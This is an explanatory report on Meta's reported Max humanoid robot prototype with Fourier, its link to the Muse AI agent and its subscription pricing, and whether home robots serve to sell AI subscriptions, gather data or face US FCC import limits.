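# Meta's Max humanoid robot and the argument that home robots are a way to sell AI subscriptions

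## The Max prototype and the Muse agent

Max is a prototype humanoid robot that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, built in 2026 with the Chinese robotics company Fourier. Since September 2026, Meta has also offered Muse, an AI agent that can answer questions and carry out tasks such as booking a trip. Meta's chief technology officer has reportedly described humanoid robots to colleagues as a physical form of Muse. Lance Ulanoff's TechRadar column *Meta's rumored humanoid robot is another AI services Trojan horse* describes such robots as a way to sell paid AI services.

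Meta has described Muse at length and announced prices for it, but has disclosed very little about Max. Most of the available information about Max comes from unnamed sources.

### Where the information about Max comes from

The Information, a subscription technology news site, broke the story on 31 October 2026 in *Meta Built Humanoid Prototype With Chinese Startup To Ramp Up Robotics Push*, citing "people familiar with the initiative". Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to AsiaOne's *Meta builds humanoid robot with Chinese startup Fourier, The Information says* (2026). Within three days, outlets in Hungary, China, Germany, France and Ukraine had retold the story. They agree closely on the robot's height, weight and chip, but this doesn't make the figures more credible because they all relied on the same article.

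Meta confirmed that it is collaborating with Fourier, but called the work research and experimentation and said it does not plan to sell these machines, according to the Hungarian site PCWPlus' *Nem megnyugtató gondolat, hogy Zuckerberg a kínaiakkal csinál humanioid robotokat* (2026). *Meta teste un robot* (Olivier, 2026) reports the same. The robot's specifications, its showing to staff and the plans for a second version are still known only from The Information's sources.

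Fourier has been more guarded than Meta. It told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, only that it would share any updates through official channels. Liu and Tao (2026), in *Meta's reported humanoid robot tie-up with Fourier spotlights China-US robotics complementarity*, noted that Fourier had not formally confirmed the work. They also point to public job postings, which do not depend on The Information's sources. Meta advertised for a robotics supplier development engineer in Shanghai in September 2026. In October it advertised for a product design engineer in Shenzhen for its Robotics Studio, a role that runs from early design to mass production. The postings support the claim that Meta is building up robotics work in China, but they are not evidence about Max in particular.

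### The robot and its planned successor

Meta and Fourier built the first prototype in three months, according to TechNode's *Meta reportedly builds humanoid robot prototype with China's Fourier* (2026). Meta reportedly showed it to employees at an internal event in late August, according to PCWPlus. If it was finished by then, work began by about the end of May. Liu and Tao write that members of Meta's robotics team travelled to China for the project, and that Li-Chen Miller, a Meta vice president responsible for robotics products, worked from Fourier's Shanghai factory for nearly two months. Work on the second version, Max 2, began in September.

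Three other secondhand reports add hardware details: the Chinese business site TMTPost's *傅里叶帮Meta研发机器人原型，打造“Muse物理化身”*, Hintze's German article *Meta bringt seine KI auf zwei Beine*, and the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Meta створила гуманоїда для ШІ Muse* (2026). The table lists the details of Max beside the changes reported for Max 2.

| Part | Max, as reported | Change reported for Max 2 | Relayed by |
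|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 1.5 m tall, about 48 kg | None reported | PCWPlus, TMTPost |
| Computer | Nvidia Jetson Thor chip, with a separate software platform for controlling movement | None reported | TMTPost |
| Torso | Speakers in the chest | New torso design | TechNode, Liu and Tao |
| Hands | Five fingers, able to pick up small objects | Reworked mechanics for finer control | PCWPlus, TMTPost |
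| Display | A screen for a face, which imitates human expressions | A projector for showing images | PCWPlus, TMTPost |
| Sensing | Cameras and sensors that pick up gestures at up to 3 m and voices at up to 5 m | Extra sensors for climbing stairs | InternetUA |

The sensing ranges are less certain than the other details. They appear in InternetUA's article, which credits the news agency RBC-Ukraine, which in turn credits The Information. The description of the movement-control software is also less certain, because only TMTPost reports it.

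Jetson Thor is a computer that Nvidia, the American chip company, designed to run AI models inside a robot. It lets Max do at least some of its processing on board, while Muse runs on Meta's servers. It is unclear how a finished robot would divide the work between the two, and that division would affect what an owner loses by not paying a monthly fee.

The changes planned for Max 2 suggest how far the first machine is from doing housework. Many homes have stairs, and most chores depend on the hands. Hintze writes that it remains hard for any household humanoid to recognise objects reliably, grip them safely, get around obstacles and act without help in changing surroundings. Sandle (2026) similarly wrote on 11 November, in *Meta's Max brings the 'Rosie the Robot' dream closer*, that a machine that folds laundry must also understand a home well enough not to trip over the laundry basket.

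### Fourier

Fourier started in Shanghai in 2015 as a maker of rehabilitation robots and later moved into humanoids. Liu and Tao trace its humanoids from two early models, the GR-1 and GR-2, to the GR-3 of August 2025, which the company designed for companionship and assisted care. Fourier had also released the N1, its first humanoid with an open-source design, in April 2025. Meta's partner had therefore already built several generations of humanoids, including one for a purpose related to home use, which makes a three-month build easier to believe. Hintze reports that Max uses Fourier's hardware, so Meta didn't have to design the main components itself.

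Meta's reasons for choosing a Shanghai supplier over an American one can only be inferred. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told the Global Times that hardware manufacturing is a relative weakness for Meta, and that Fourier has mass-production experience and much lower costs than its American counterparts. Chen's explanation assumed the report was accurate and included no figures.

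The partnership has a regulatory drawback. Hintze writes that the US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates communications equipment, has for now barred connected robots from abroad amid American worries about data leaks and remote access. That restriction is less of a problem for a research prototype than for a product meant for American homes.

### What Muse does

Meta launched the Muse agent in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse runs on a similarly named AI model, Muse Spark. Meta had released version 1.3 of the model six days earlier, with improvements in coding and agent-style tasks, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

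Users message Muse as they would a person, either in its own app or in WhatsApp. They can ask for a small errand, such as sending an email, or set a longer goal, such as selling a car for a good price. For a longer goal, the agent draws up a plan and keeps working after the user closes the app, returning to the user when something changes or when it needs approval. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), gives the example of a recipe video saved on Instagram, which Muse can turn into a grocery list and then a dinner-party menu that suits the guests' dietary restrictions. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* explains that the agent also has a file system and a terminal, a text window for running commands, so it can build small tools such as a spending tracker.

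Muse runs on a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud for each user. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and one physical server can host many of them, each isolated from the others. The user's virtual machine holds the agent, a web browser, the user's data and the logins for any service the user has connected. When Muse books a hotel, the browser that fills in the form runs in a Meta data center, and the user's phone only displays the conversation and the results.

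A second program, Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same virtual machine and controls Muse's access to the internet and connected services. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, need the user's consent, while lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised go ahead. For payments, a Stripe service issues a single-use card number, which keeps the real card details hidden.

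By default, Meta can use the queries people send to its models, though they can turn this off, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta states that it does not share Muse conversations, or the data on a user's virtual machine, with its advertising systems. It also promised a confidential version before the end of 2026, which would encrypt the contents with a key that only the user holds, so that Meta could not read them.

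### What Muse costs

Muse has a free tier and two paid plans, Power at $20 a month and Maximum at $100 a month. At launch, the paid plans offered more of the same service. tbreak reported that a meter in the app warns users before they would have to pay to keep using it.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for "the vast majority of users". He said the paid tiers were for "real power users" and would help cover computing costs. Muse carries no advertising, though Wang said the company was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. His comments describe the fee as a charge for heavy use rather than one every user pays, but they reflect what Meta expected at launch and do not show how many people have since paid.

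The two prices had not changed by mid-November, but subscribers were getting a new feature. On 12 November TechCrunch reported that Muse could now telephone American businesses on a user's behalf, and that only paying subscribers would be able to use this. Owen (2026), in *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you*, repeats the allowances from the same report. A subscription of $20 a month buys 500 million "Muse tokens" a week, and one of $100 buys 3 billion. Tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, in which AI companies measure use. The phone calls are the more revealing change, because they reserve a whole function for subscribers, whereas the launch plans had sold extra usage. It is less certain how useful the calls are, since many businesses hang up on AI callers.

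Muse had reached four countries by October. Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* (2026) gave expected Indian prices of 1,799 and 8,999 rupees a month, which Meta had not confirmed. The article shortens the top plan's name to "Max", which is unrelated to the robot.

Meta also sells other subscriptions. A week after the Muse launch, it announced new tiers of Meta One, its plans for businesses, creators and what it calls "AI power users", priced from $2.99 to $499 a month (Bell, 2026, *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'*). Monthly fees were already part of Meta's business before anyone outside the company had heard of Max.

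### The "physical embodiment" of Muse

The link between the robot and the agent is based on a remark by Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. TMTPost reports that Bosworth has described humanoid robots inside the company as the "physical embodiment" of Muse (translated here from Chinese), able to carry out practical tasks in the home. Accounts of the remark differ in strength. According to Hintze, Bosworth called humanoids a *possible* embodiment of the agent. InternetUA describes giving Muse a body as the main purpose of the project. PCWPlus describes a longer-term idea in which humanoids might help with household tasks as physical counterparts of Muse. Because the remark was internal and reached the public through unnamed sources, its general sense is more reliable than any exact wording.

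Muse can order groceries but cannot put them away. An agent that already has a person's calendar, shopping habits and standing permissions would be a natural source of instructions for a robot, and the owner could keep giving orders through the same chat. But the remark describes a direction for the technology, not the business terms. Muse on a robot could come free with the hardware, be covered by the existing $20 and $100 plans, or require a new plan.

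TMTPost, again citing unnamed sources, reported that the project is eventually meant to produce a finished consumer product, with no timetable for its release. As of the November 2026 reports, Meta had not announced a price, sale date or subscription for a robot. TechNode described the existing units as research machines, and Sandle was still calling Max a prototype on 11 November.

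## TechRadar's argument that home robots exist to sell AI subscriptions

Meta has published no terms for using Muse on a robot, and Lance Ulanoff's TechRadar opinion column of 3 November 2026 in effect predicts them. The column appeared three days after The Information's story about Max. It also names Tesla, Unitree, Figure, 1X and Boston Dynamics among the companies racing to put robots into homes as companions, assistants and cleaners. Meta is the clearest case because of the reported remark that its humanoid would be a physical embodiment of Muse. Ulanoff thinks hardly anyone has stated the whole industry's motive so plainly.

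### The steps of the argument

The subscription argument has five steps:

1. Robotics companies and their AI partners are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.
2. To justify that spending, they need consumers to adopt their AI systems, which are increasingly unpopular.
3. A robot that helps around the house gets those systems into homes that might not otherwise have wanted them.
4. The robot's owner then pays a monthly fee for the AI.
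5. The fees help to pay for more robots and more AI.

The first three steps come from Ulanoff's opening paragraphs. The last two come from the column's headline, which ends "this is how you end up paying for the robot and AI revolution", from a subheading about a hidden cost, and from a Turkish article, Webtekno's *Meta, Yeni Bir İnsansı Robot Üzerinde Çalışıyor*. The monthly fee comes from Webtekno. Its summary says Meta aims to tie consumers to monthly subscriptions so that they finance the AI revolution themselves, but Meta has announced no such aim.

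Step four is the most persuasive because it doesn't assume bad intent. An AI service keeps costing its provider money after the sale. Muse already uses a virtual machine for each user and keeps running when the app is closed, and a robot would also have to interpret speech and camera images. If a company charged only once, it would have to guess how many years of computing each buyer would use. Sony faced this problem with its robot dog, Aibo. According to Literary Hub's *On what emotional attachment to robots might mean for the future*, Sony runs some of the dog's computation and memory on its own servers and requires owners to have a cloud subscription, which lets the company expand capacity as demand grows. A humanoid that relied on servers would give Meta the same reason to charge monthly.

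Step three is weaker. People who avoid chatbots might still want someone else to fold the laundry, so a robot could sell them AI in the form of housework. But a robot also demands more trust than an app. After a humanoid was filmed accidentally kicking a child in the chest, Ulanoff made this point in June in *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* (2026), arguing that it was time to rethink bringing these early machines into homes. People who are wary of AI on a phone have more to worry about with a robot that can walk around their home.

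A robot is also an expensive way to reach reluctant users. Meta already offers Muse free inside WhatsApp. NEO, 1X's home humanoid, costs $20,000 or $499 a month, according to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*. Step three would be stronger if it argued that a robot makes AI useful enough to charge for, rather than that it sneaks AI into the home. Someone who would never pay $20 a month for help with email might pay it for a clean kitchen.

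Steps two and four also leave a gap, because people can adopt AI without paying for it. Ulanoff writes that companies need people to *adopt* AI to justify their spending, and free users count towards adoption. Meta has particular reason to value free users, because advertising brings in 98% of its revenue, according to Fortune's *Meta prepares to join the cloud infrastructure fray* (2026), and most of the people who see those ads pay Meta nothing. Muse carries no advertising, but given that history, Meta could want its agent in as many homes as possible and still give most of the service away. Ulanoff could therefore be right that robots are a way to spread AI even if he is wrong that their owners will pay for it every month.

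The argument also fits some of the six companies better than others. Meta owns both the agent and the robot project, so it would keep any subscription fee. Ulanoff allows that some robot makers may rely on "frontier and LLM partners", meaning companies that develop the most advanced AI systems or the large language models behind chatbots. Those robot makers would have to share the fee or leave it to the partner, so they would depend more on income from the robot.

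Tesla's plans suggest that the hardware could itself be a large business. Shah (2026), in *They're coming for our bodies*, writes that Tesla has converted car assembly lines in Fremont, California, to make its Optimus humanoid, and that Elon Musk hopes to produce a million a year. At NEO's price of $20,000, a million robots would bring in $20 billion. A buyer on Muse's $20-a-month plan would take more than 83 years to pay $20,000 in fees. These figures are revenue, not profit, and building a robot may use up most of its price. Even so, it is hard to describe a $20,000 machine as merely a way to sell a $20 plan, unless the company sells the machine at little or no profit or charges far more for the AI.

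### Similar arguments before and after the column

Webtekno is probably repeating Ulanoff's argument, so it should not count as a second opinion. It asks in its headline whether the robot is a new servant or a billion-dollar trap, and its phrase about consumers financing the AI revolution closely matches TechRadar's headline.

The idea of pairing a Meta robot with a subscription is older than Muse, though it began as a joke. On 18 February 2025, shortly after Bloomberg reported that Meta was starting a humanoid project, Spencer (2025), in *Is Mark Zuckerberg a Robot?*, imagined a sales pitch for a subscription to Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses with a robot on the side. The robot was an extra in that pitch, whereas Ulanoff argues that buying the robot leads to the subscription. Spencer did not develop the idea, and mainly complained that Meta had failed repeatedly at hardware and had little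 chance of building a machine that could do the laundry.

Karl Bode made a fuller argument of the same kind in the technology blog Techdirt on 6 July 2026, after Meta introduced usage restrictions on its AI glasses. He compared the restrictions to those of Comcast, the American internet provider, and took them as a sign that Meta was trying to recoup its AI costs, at a time when AI companies in general were raising prices. His article came four months before Ulanoff's column and concerned a product that people were already buying in large numbers, so it independently supports the general pattern, in which a company sells a device and then looks to its users to cover the cost of the AI. The motive is still Bode's interpretation, and a company might also limit use because it is short of computing capacity.

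Ulanoff's headline calls Max "another" Trojan horse but doesn't name the earlier ones. The most natural reading is that Max joins the other five companies' robots, since Ulanoff writes that its description would fit almost any consumer humanoid. The headline may also allude to the glasses, or to a phone. Fortune reported in July that SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, had shown investors a prototype handset intended to help people use the company's AI services.

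Shah's column, published two weeks after Ulanoff's, agrees that home robots are the AI industry's next step, from dominating the online world to dominating the physical one. But Shah worries about control and human relationships rather than monthly bills. Shah argues that robots that cook, serve meals and walk dogs would replace dealings between people with one-sided relationships to a company's product, and would erode the trust that societies need. Shah also expects the project to fail, which would leave few owners to charge for subscriptions.

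Two writers who commented just before Ulanoff were more cautious. Wallis (2026), in *What's happening with humanoid domestic robots?*, wrote that there was little reliable information yet and advised readers to trust nothing without proof. That advice applies to predictions about fees as much as to companies' promises about housework. Pal (2026), in *Meta is already working on its second-gen humanoid robot*, described Max 2 as a way to explore how to bring Muse into homes, and a household launch as still far off. Meta would have years to change its prices before it sold a robot, so the current plans for Muse are a weak guide to what an owner would pay.

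### Whether the Trojan horse image fits

In the Greek story, the Trojans pull a wooden horse into their city without knowing that enemy soldiers are hiding inside. Comparing robots to the horse implies that buyers do not know what they are letting into their homes.

Taken literally, this is a poor description of Meta's conduct. Meta sells Muse under its own name and has offered paid plans since the launch. According to TechRadar's *Meta wants you to pay for more AI*, Meta One subscriptions include a $7.99 monthly plan, Core, and a $19.99 plan, Premium, for people who want to generate more images and videos or use more of Meta's AI tools. If the purpose of Max is to give Muse a body, then Muse would be the robot's main selling point, and buyers would probably know that the robot contains AI.

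Meta has not been completely open. Its launch post mentioned paid Muse plans but gave no prices, as Gear Live (2026) pointed out the next day, and the remark about embodiment came out only through a leak. But TechCrunch had already reported the prices, which Gear Live repeated, so they were easy to find.

A defender of the image can reply that the hidden part is the running cost. This is closer to the warning in TechRadar's subheading, and Sony's robot dog Aibo shows how it can happen. Aibo cost $2,899.99 when Literary Hub described it, with the first three years of the compulsory cloud subscription free. Sony had not yet announced the price after that, so buyers knew a fee was coming but could not work out the dog's total cost. By the first bill they would have lived with the dog for three years, and many would have grown fond of it. Ulanoff's subheading describes the home robot as a "best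 friend", and an owner who sees it that way would find it hard to refuse a new charge.

The reply doesn't hold for every robot on sale. 1X openly advertises NEO's high monthly price of $499, with a six-month minimum commitment, and eWeek reports that the payment covers both access to the robot and its use. The fee is also for the whole robot, whereas Ulanoff's argument is about paying for the AI inside.

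The image fits best when a company sets or changes the terms after people have bought the device, as in Bode's example of the glasses. Muse's phone calls are a milder case. Meta limited them to paying subscribers two months after launch, but free users did not lose anything they had been relying on. A closer match would be a robot that could do a chore when bought but later needed a paid plan to keep doing it. Meta has neither proposed this nor ruled it out.

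Other critics use a similar image but think the devices hide surveillance. Glassner (2026), in *"Smart" Devices Are Surveillance Gear*, calls smart devices free platforms for "unwelcome agents". Glassner's main example is the smart speaker, whose name draws attention to the speaker even though the new part was the microphone. Google's and Amazon's versions send whatever follows the activation phrase to the company's servers. Bode (2026), in *Meta's Latest AI Product Is A Terrifying And Hilarious Mess*, similarly regards Muse's cartoon mascot, Jolly, as a cute front for surveillance by an advertising monopoly.

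The idea of a Meta robot drew the same objection from the start. SlashGear's *After Facebook, Would You Trust A Meta-Powered Humanoid Robot In Your Home?* cited Meta's privacy penalties, including a $1.3 billion fine in Europe and a $5 billion penalty in the United States. Gear Live applied the objection to Muse's safeguards. Sentinel, the program that checks what Muse does, is a Meta program on a Meta server, and Meta writes the record of approvals, so outsiders have to trust the company to enforce its rules against itself.

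The Trojan horse image fits data collection better than fees, because owners can see a monthly charge on a bank statement and object to it, but they can't see what happens to a recording after it leaves the house. Permission settings only partly solve this problem. Meta's executives acknowledged to Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving requests by reflex. A household robot would perform many small actions a day. A company could both charge a fee and collect data, but if Meta mainly wanted data, it would have reason to keep the AI service cheap or free so that more people used it.

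### Whether AI is as unpopular as the argument assumes

In the second step of his argument, Ulanoff claims that AI systems are "increasingly" unpopular. The best way to test this is to survey similar groups of people with the same question over several years. There is much less evidence about Meta's own products, and it is mixed.

When Meta launched its Meta One plans, the horror novelist Joe Hill jokingly asked on Threads, Meta's social network, whether Meta could pay him and supply no AI at all. TechRadar built an article around the post and suggested that people might rather pay to make AI go away. Hill's joke describes a real annoyance with Meta for adding AI to apps that people joined for other reasons. But it is one person's reaction, and we can't tell from it how common the feeling is or whether it is growing.

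The demand for Muse is evidence on the other side. By 23 September, about two weeks after its launch, the app had reached the top of the iPhone download chart in the United States, ahead of ChatGPT. Pearl (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors*, called this a sign of significant curiosity "if nothing else", and thought that a test version of the phone-call feature might have helped. The ranking supports little more than that, because downloading a free app takes a few seconds and the chart does not show who paid or who was still using the app a month later. Some of the appeal may also have come from human work rather than AI, since Pearl's article covers a Reuters report that Meta had tested passing some tasks to a "human concierge", a contractor who made the phone calls.

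Orders for home robots are a more demanding test because they involve much more money. Shah writes that more than 10,000 people have ordered a NEO, so some people want a humanoid at home despite the price and the early state of the technology. But people who order an unproven $20,000 robot are probably enthusiasts, and most of them likely use AI already. This is a problem for step three, because home robots would, at least at first, go mainly to people who already welcome AI and do little to win over those who dislike it.

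Dislike doesn't reliably predict sales in any case, because people can resent a company, or AI in general, and still use a product that saves them time. Bode, who is critical of Meta's glasses, conceded in Techdirt that people were apparently buying a lot of them.

The subscription argument could be made without the claim about unpopularity. It depends on too few people paying for AI as it is now sold, which can be true even of a service people like. Meta expected the free version of Muse to be enough for most users. A company with millions of contented free users has as much reason as an unpopular one to look for something they would pay for, and housework is a plausible candidate.

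## Other accounts of why Meta is building a robot

Ulanoff's argument depends on Meta eventually selling a robot to households and charging them for the AI inside it. There are three other accounts of the project, and the four differ most on who would pay Meta. Meta describes Max as research. Andrew Bosworth has described a plan to supply software to other robot makers. Privacy critics expect Meta to profit from the data its products collect, mainly through advertising.

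### Max as research

Meta says that Max is a research project and that it does not plan to sell these robots. That statement deserves some weight because Meta made it publicly, while the other reports about Max's purpose come from unnamed people.

But the statement covers only "these machines," meaning the existing prototypes, and companies seldom sell their first prototypes. Meta could sell a later robot without contradicting it.

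The Information's sources expect it to do so, and TechNode reports that the prototypes are meant to help develop a future consumer robot. The Information also presented Max as part of a push to develop robots "for people's homes". Meta and the sources can both be right, since Meta is describing the current machines and the sources are describing what may follow.

Meta's lack of a product announcement reveals little about its plans. In May 2026, THE Journal's *Meta Pushes into Physical AI with Acquisition of Robotics AI Startup* (2026) noted that the company had announced neither a consumer humanoid nor a timeline for one. It still had announced neither in November, although by then it had reportedly built one humanoid and started on a second.

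The reported changes for Max 2 suggest an interest in a home product. They include a projector, which a household assistant could use to show a recipe on the kitchen wall but which is of little use to engineers studying grip or balance. Meta's October job advertisement in Shenzhen, for a role running from early design to mass production, also suggests a home product, though it did not mention Max. The quick build with Fourier's hardware fits research better, since a team that wants a robot to test its AI on can save years by starting with another company's.

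The subscription argument fails for Max if Meta is building the robot only for research, because a robot without buyers brings in no fees. If research is only the current stage, the two accounts conflict mainly over timing. Meta is paying for its data centers now, and fees from a robot with no release date seem unlikely to have been a major reason for that spending.

### Whether Meta could sell a Fourier-built robot in the United States

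US rules give Meta another reason to keep Max in the laboratory. On 28 July 2026, when Max was probably still being built, the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. The list covers equipment that the US government considers an unacceptable risk to national security or to Americans' safety.

A group of government agencies convened by the White House made that judgement and sent it to the FCC as a formal finding the day before. The law requires the FCC to list equipment after such a finding. The agencies warned that attackers could tamper with a robot's data or movements, use its recordings to spy on Americans, or take control of it remotely. They also objected to relying on foreign suppliers.

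Equipment on the Covered List cannot get FCC authorisation, which most electronic devices need before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the restriction applies to new models, so people can keep the robots they own and shops can go on selling models the FCC had already authorised.

The law firm guide Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) sets out the definition. A robot falls under the listing if it meets all of these conditions:

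- It moves on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from a human operator, following commands, sensor data or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation.

A consumer version of Max would almost certainly qualify. Max reportedly weighs about 48 kg and has cameras. The reports do not describe its network connection, but a robot that relied on Muse would need one to reach Meta's servers. Running the AI in an American data center would not exempt the robot, because the definition includes software that runs remotely.

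The term "foreign-produced" is also broad. It covers any robot that fails the test for an American product in the government's Buy American rules, whatever the maker's nationality. To pass, a manufacturer must build the robot in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of the total cost of components. That threshold rises to 75% in 2029, according to another law firm's guide, Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). American design doesn't count towards the test, so a robot that Meta designed in California and Fourier built in Shanghai would still be foreign-produced.

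Meta can keep experimenting with prototypes. Compliance Gate's *FCC Bans on Imported Robots*, a guide for importers, explains that companies may import small batches of unauthorised devices for development and testing, as long as they do not market or sell them. Work in Fourier's Shanghai factory does not involve importing a robot.

The condition against marketing and selling closely matches Meta's public statement. If Meta has brought any prototypes into the United States, it has a legal reason to describe them as experimental and not for sale, whatever it plans to do later. Whether any have entered the country is unknown, because the reports do not give the location of the employee event where Meta showed Max.

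Meta could not sell Americans a new consumer robot made in Shanghai without a Conditional Approval, an exemption granted by the Department of War. An applicant has to disclose its ownership, all of the robot's components and their countries of origin, and the source of its software. It must also submit a dated plan for moving production to the United States, including hiring and investment. The application deadline of 1 January 2028 is tight because Meta's robot has no release date.

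Fourier's role would make approval harder. *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, a guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, considers approval "highly unlikely" for a product that depends significantly on Chinese suppliers, even if the applicant promises to move production. It adds that the companies approved so far in other product categories have mostly been based in the United States or allied countries. The first robot approvals fit that pattern, going to four lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna on 9 September, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots*. Robots can therefore get the exemption, but a lawn mower from a NATO country is a much easier case than a Chinese-built humanoid with cameras in the home.

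**A consumer robot made in the United States.** Meta could keep Fourier as a parts supplier and build the robot in America. The FCC has not listed robot components separately, so Meta could import motors or hands as long as the finished robot passed the cost test. The robot might not even need to pass, because the Buy American rules generally waive that test for commercial off-the-shelf products, meaning goods already sold in quantity to the public. If a home robot qualified, building it in America might be enough. But a new model might not qualify before it goes on sale.

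Either route would lose some of Fourier's appeal. Chen Jing, the analyst quoted by the Global Times, thought Meta had chosen Fourier partly for its much lower costs. Building in America with mostly American parts would probably make the robot more expensive, and Meta would have to raise the price or accept a lower margin. A lower margin would give Meta more reason to charge a monthly fee, but a higher price would reduce the number of owners it could charge.

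Meta could also sell a Chinese-built robot outside the United States, where the FCC's rules do not apply. But that would keep a robot meant to embody Muse out of the country where Meta first launched the agent.

Meta and Fourier reportedly began Max 2 in September, more than a month after the listing, so Meta was evidently willing to keep working on a robot it could not easily sell in the United States. That fits Meta's description of the work as research, but it also fits a plan to learn from Fourier now and manufacture elsewhere later.

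### Licensing the software to other robot makers

The idea that Meta wants to supply other companies dates from the first public reports of the project. Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that Meta was starting work on humanoids. PYMNTS's *Meta Acquires ARI to Fuel Humanoid Robot Push* summarises the plan reported that month. Meta would develop its own humanoid hardware, with a focus on household chores, as well as AI, sensors and software for other companies to use in robots that they made and sold.

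Mashdigi's *Meta’s Reality Labs seems to be working with China’s Unitree Robotics* says Meta would build some robots, but its main goal was to support other manufacturers, much as Google supports phone makers with Android. The robots would start with chores such as folding clothes, serving water and loading dishwashers. Meta was also in early talks with Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, and Figure AI, an American one.

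Bosworth supported this account in a September 2025 interview. He called software the bottleneck in humanoid robotics, compared Meta's plan with Android, and was indifferent to whether Meta made the hardware itself.

The reasoning is plausible. If many factories can build a capable body but nobody has software that lets a robot do kitchen work, the company that solves the software problem can supply all of them. Max offers some support for this, since Meta reportedly had a working body within three months of starting work with Fourier, while nobody has reported comparable progress on housework.

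Meta has also been investing in the software. Digital Watch's *Meta pushes deeper into robotics with key hardware move* reports that the robotics team is working with Meta's Superintelligence Lab, which is building a "world model" for skilled movement. A world model predicts how a robot's actions will change its surroundings, such as whether a glass will tip over if the robot pushes it. A robot can use these predictions to compare possible movements before trying one.

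On 1 May 2026, Meta bought Assured Robot Intelligence, a startup developing AI models for robots. Meta did not disclose the price. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026), the startup's staff, including co-founders Lerrel Pinto and Xiaolong Wang, were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs and work closely with Meta Robotics Studio.

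The purchase shows that Meta takes robot software seriously, but it is weak evidence that Meta plans to license that software, because Meta would need the same software for its own robot. In a statement quoted by PYMNTS, the startup spoke of bringing "personal superintelligence into the physical world", which sounds more like a service for individuals than a product for manufacturers.

Under an ordinary licence, the robot maker would pay Meta either a fixed amount per robot or a share of its sales. The maker would recover that cost in the robot's price, and the owner might never pay Meta directly. A hypothetical fee of $480 per robot would bring Meta as much as two years of Muse's $20-a-month plan, even if the owner stopped using the robot after a month.

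Android works differently. Google lets phone makers use the basic system without charge and earns money from the advertising and app sales that follow. If Meta copied that approach, it could give robot makers its software and earn its money from the people who used it. The comparison with Android therefore leaves open at least three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who pays Meta | What the robot's owner pays |
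|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | The robot maker | The price of the robot, which includes the licence |
| Free software with a paid Muse plan | The owner | The price of the robot and a monthly fee to Meta |
| Free software with advertising or shopping commissions | Advertisers and retailers | The price of the robot |

Only the ordinary licence and the arrangement funded by advertisers or retailers conflict with the subscription argument. The version with a paid Muse plan would strengthen it, because Meta could collect monthly fees while other companies bore the cost and risk of building robots. Meta would not need a successful robot of its own, but it would need robot makers willing to let it bill their customers. A manufacturer with its own AI would have little reason to agree.

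Under the US restrictions, a licence from Meta would not make a new Chinese-built Unitree robot eligible for sale in America, because eligibility depends on where the manufacturer builds the robot and buys its parts. But Meta could license the same software to an American manufacturer for the American market and to a Chinese one for other countries. That makes licensing more attractive than it was when Bosworth gave the interview, ten months before the FCC listing.

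The main weakness of the licensing account is that its clearest statements date from 2025, before Meta launched Muse or built Max. The newer reports describe a Meta robot for consumers and do not mention other manufacturers. Meta may have dropped the licensing plan, or it may intend Max as a demonstration for future licensees, as Google has sold its own phones partly to show what Android can do. Bosworth's description of humanoids as a physical embodiment of Muse fits either possibility, since another company could make the body.

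### Data and advertising

Privacy criticism from Karl Bode, Gear Live and SlashGear suggests that a robot could also make money for Meta through advertising, which brings in nearly all of the company's revenue. In this account, Meta would get information from the household and earn its money from advertisers.

None of this criticism is about Max. Bode and Gear Live were writing about Muse, and SlashGear was discussing a Meta humanoid before there was a known prototype. PCWPlus does write about Max, and its headline calls Zuckerberg's work on humanoids with the Chinese "not a reassuring thought" (translated from Hungarian), but the article does not explain the worry or mention advertising. Hintze's article on Max mentions data leaks only as an American concern about foreign robots. The claim that Max is a way to collect data for advertisers therefore extends older arguments about Meta, and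 it needs evidence about what a robot could record and what Meta could do with the recordings.

**What a robot could record.** A phone already reveals its owner's location, messages, searches and purchases. But it spends much of the day in a pocket or face down on a table, and its owner usually decides when to point the camera at something. A walking robot has to watch its surroundings to move safely, so it would see each room it entered, and it could build a map of the home to navigate.

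Housework would give a robot more information about a household. A robot that puts away groceries has to look inside the cupboards, where it could see which brands a family buys and how quickly they run out. One that does the laundry could see clothing sizes, and one that tidies a bedroom might see medicines. It could also detect things that nobody would think to type into a phone, such as a broken chair or an unused room.

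Max would also record children, guests and cleaners, who have not accepted Meta's terms and might not know what it was storing. It can reportedly pick up voices up to five metres away, enough to cover most of a living room. A phone can also overhear visitors, but it does not follow its owner from room to room or turn towards whoever is speaking.

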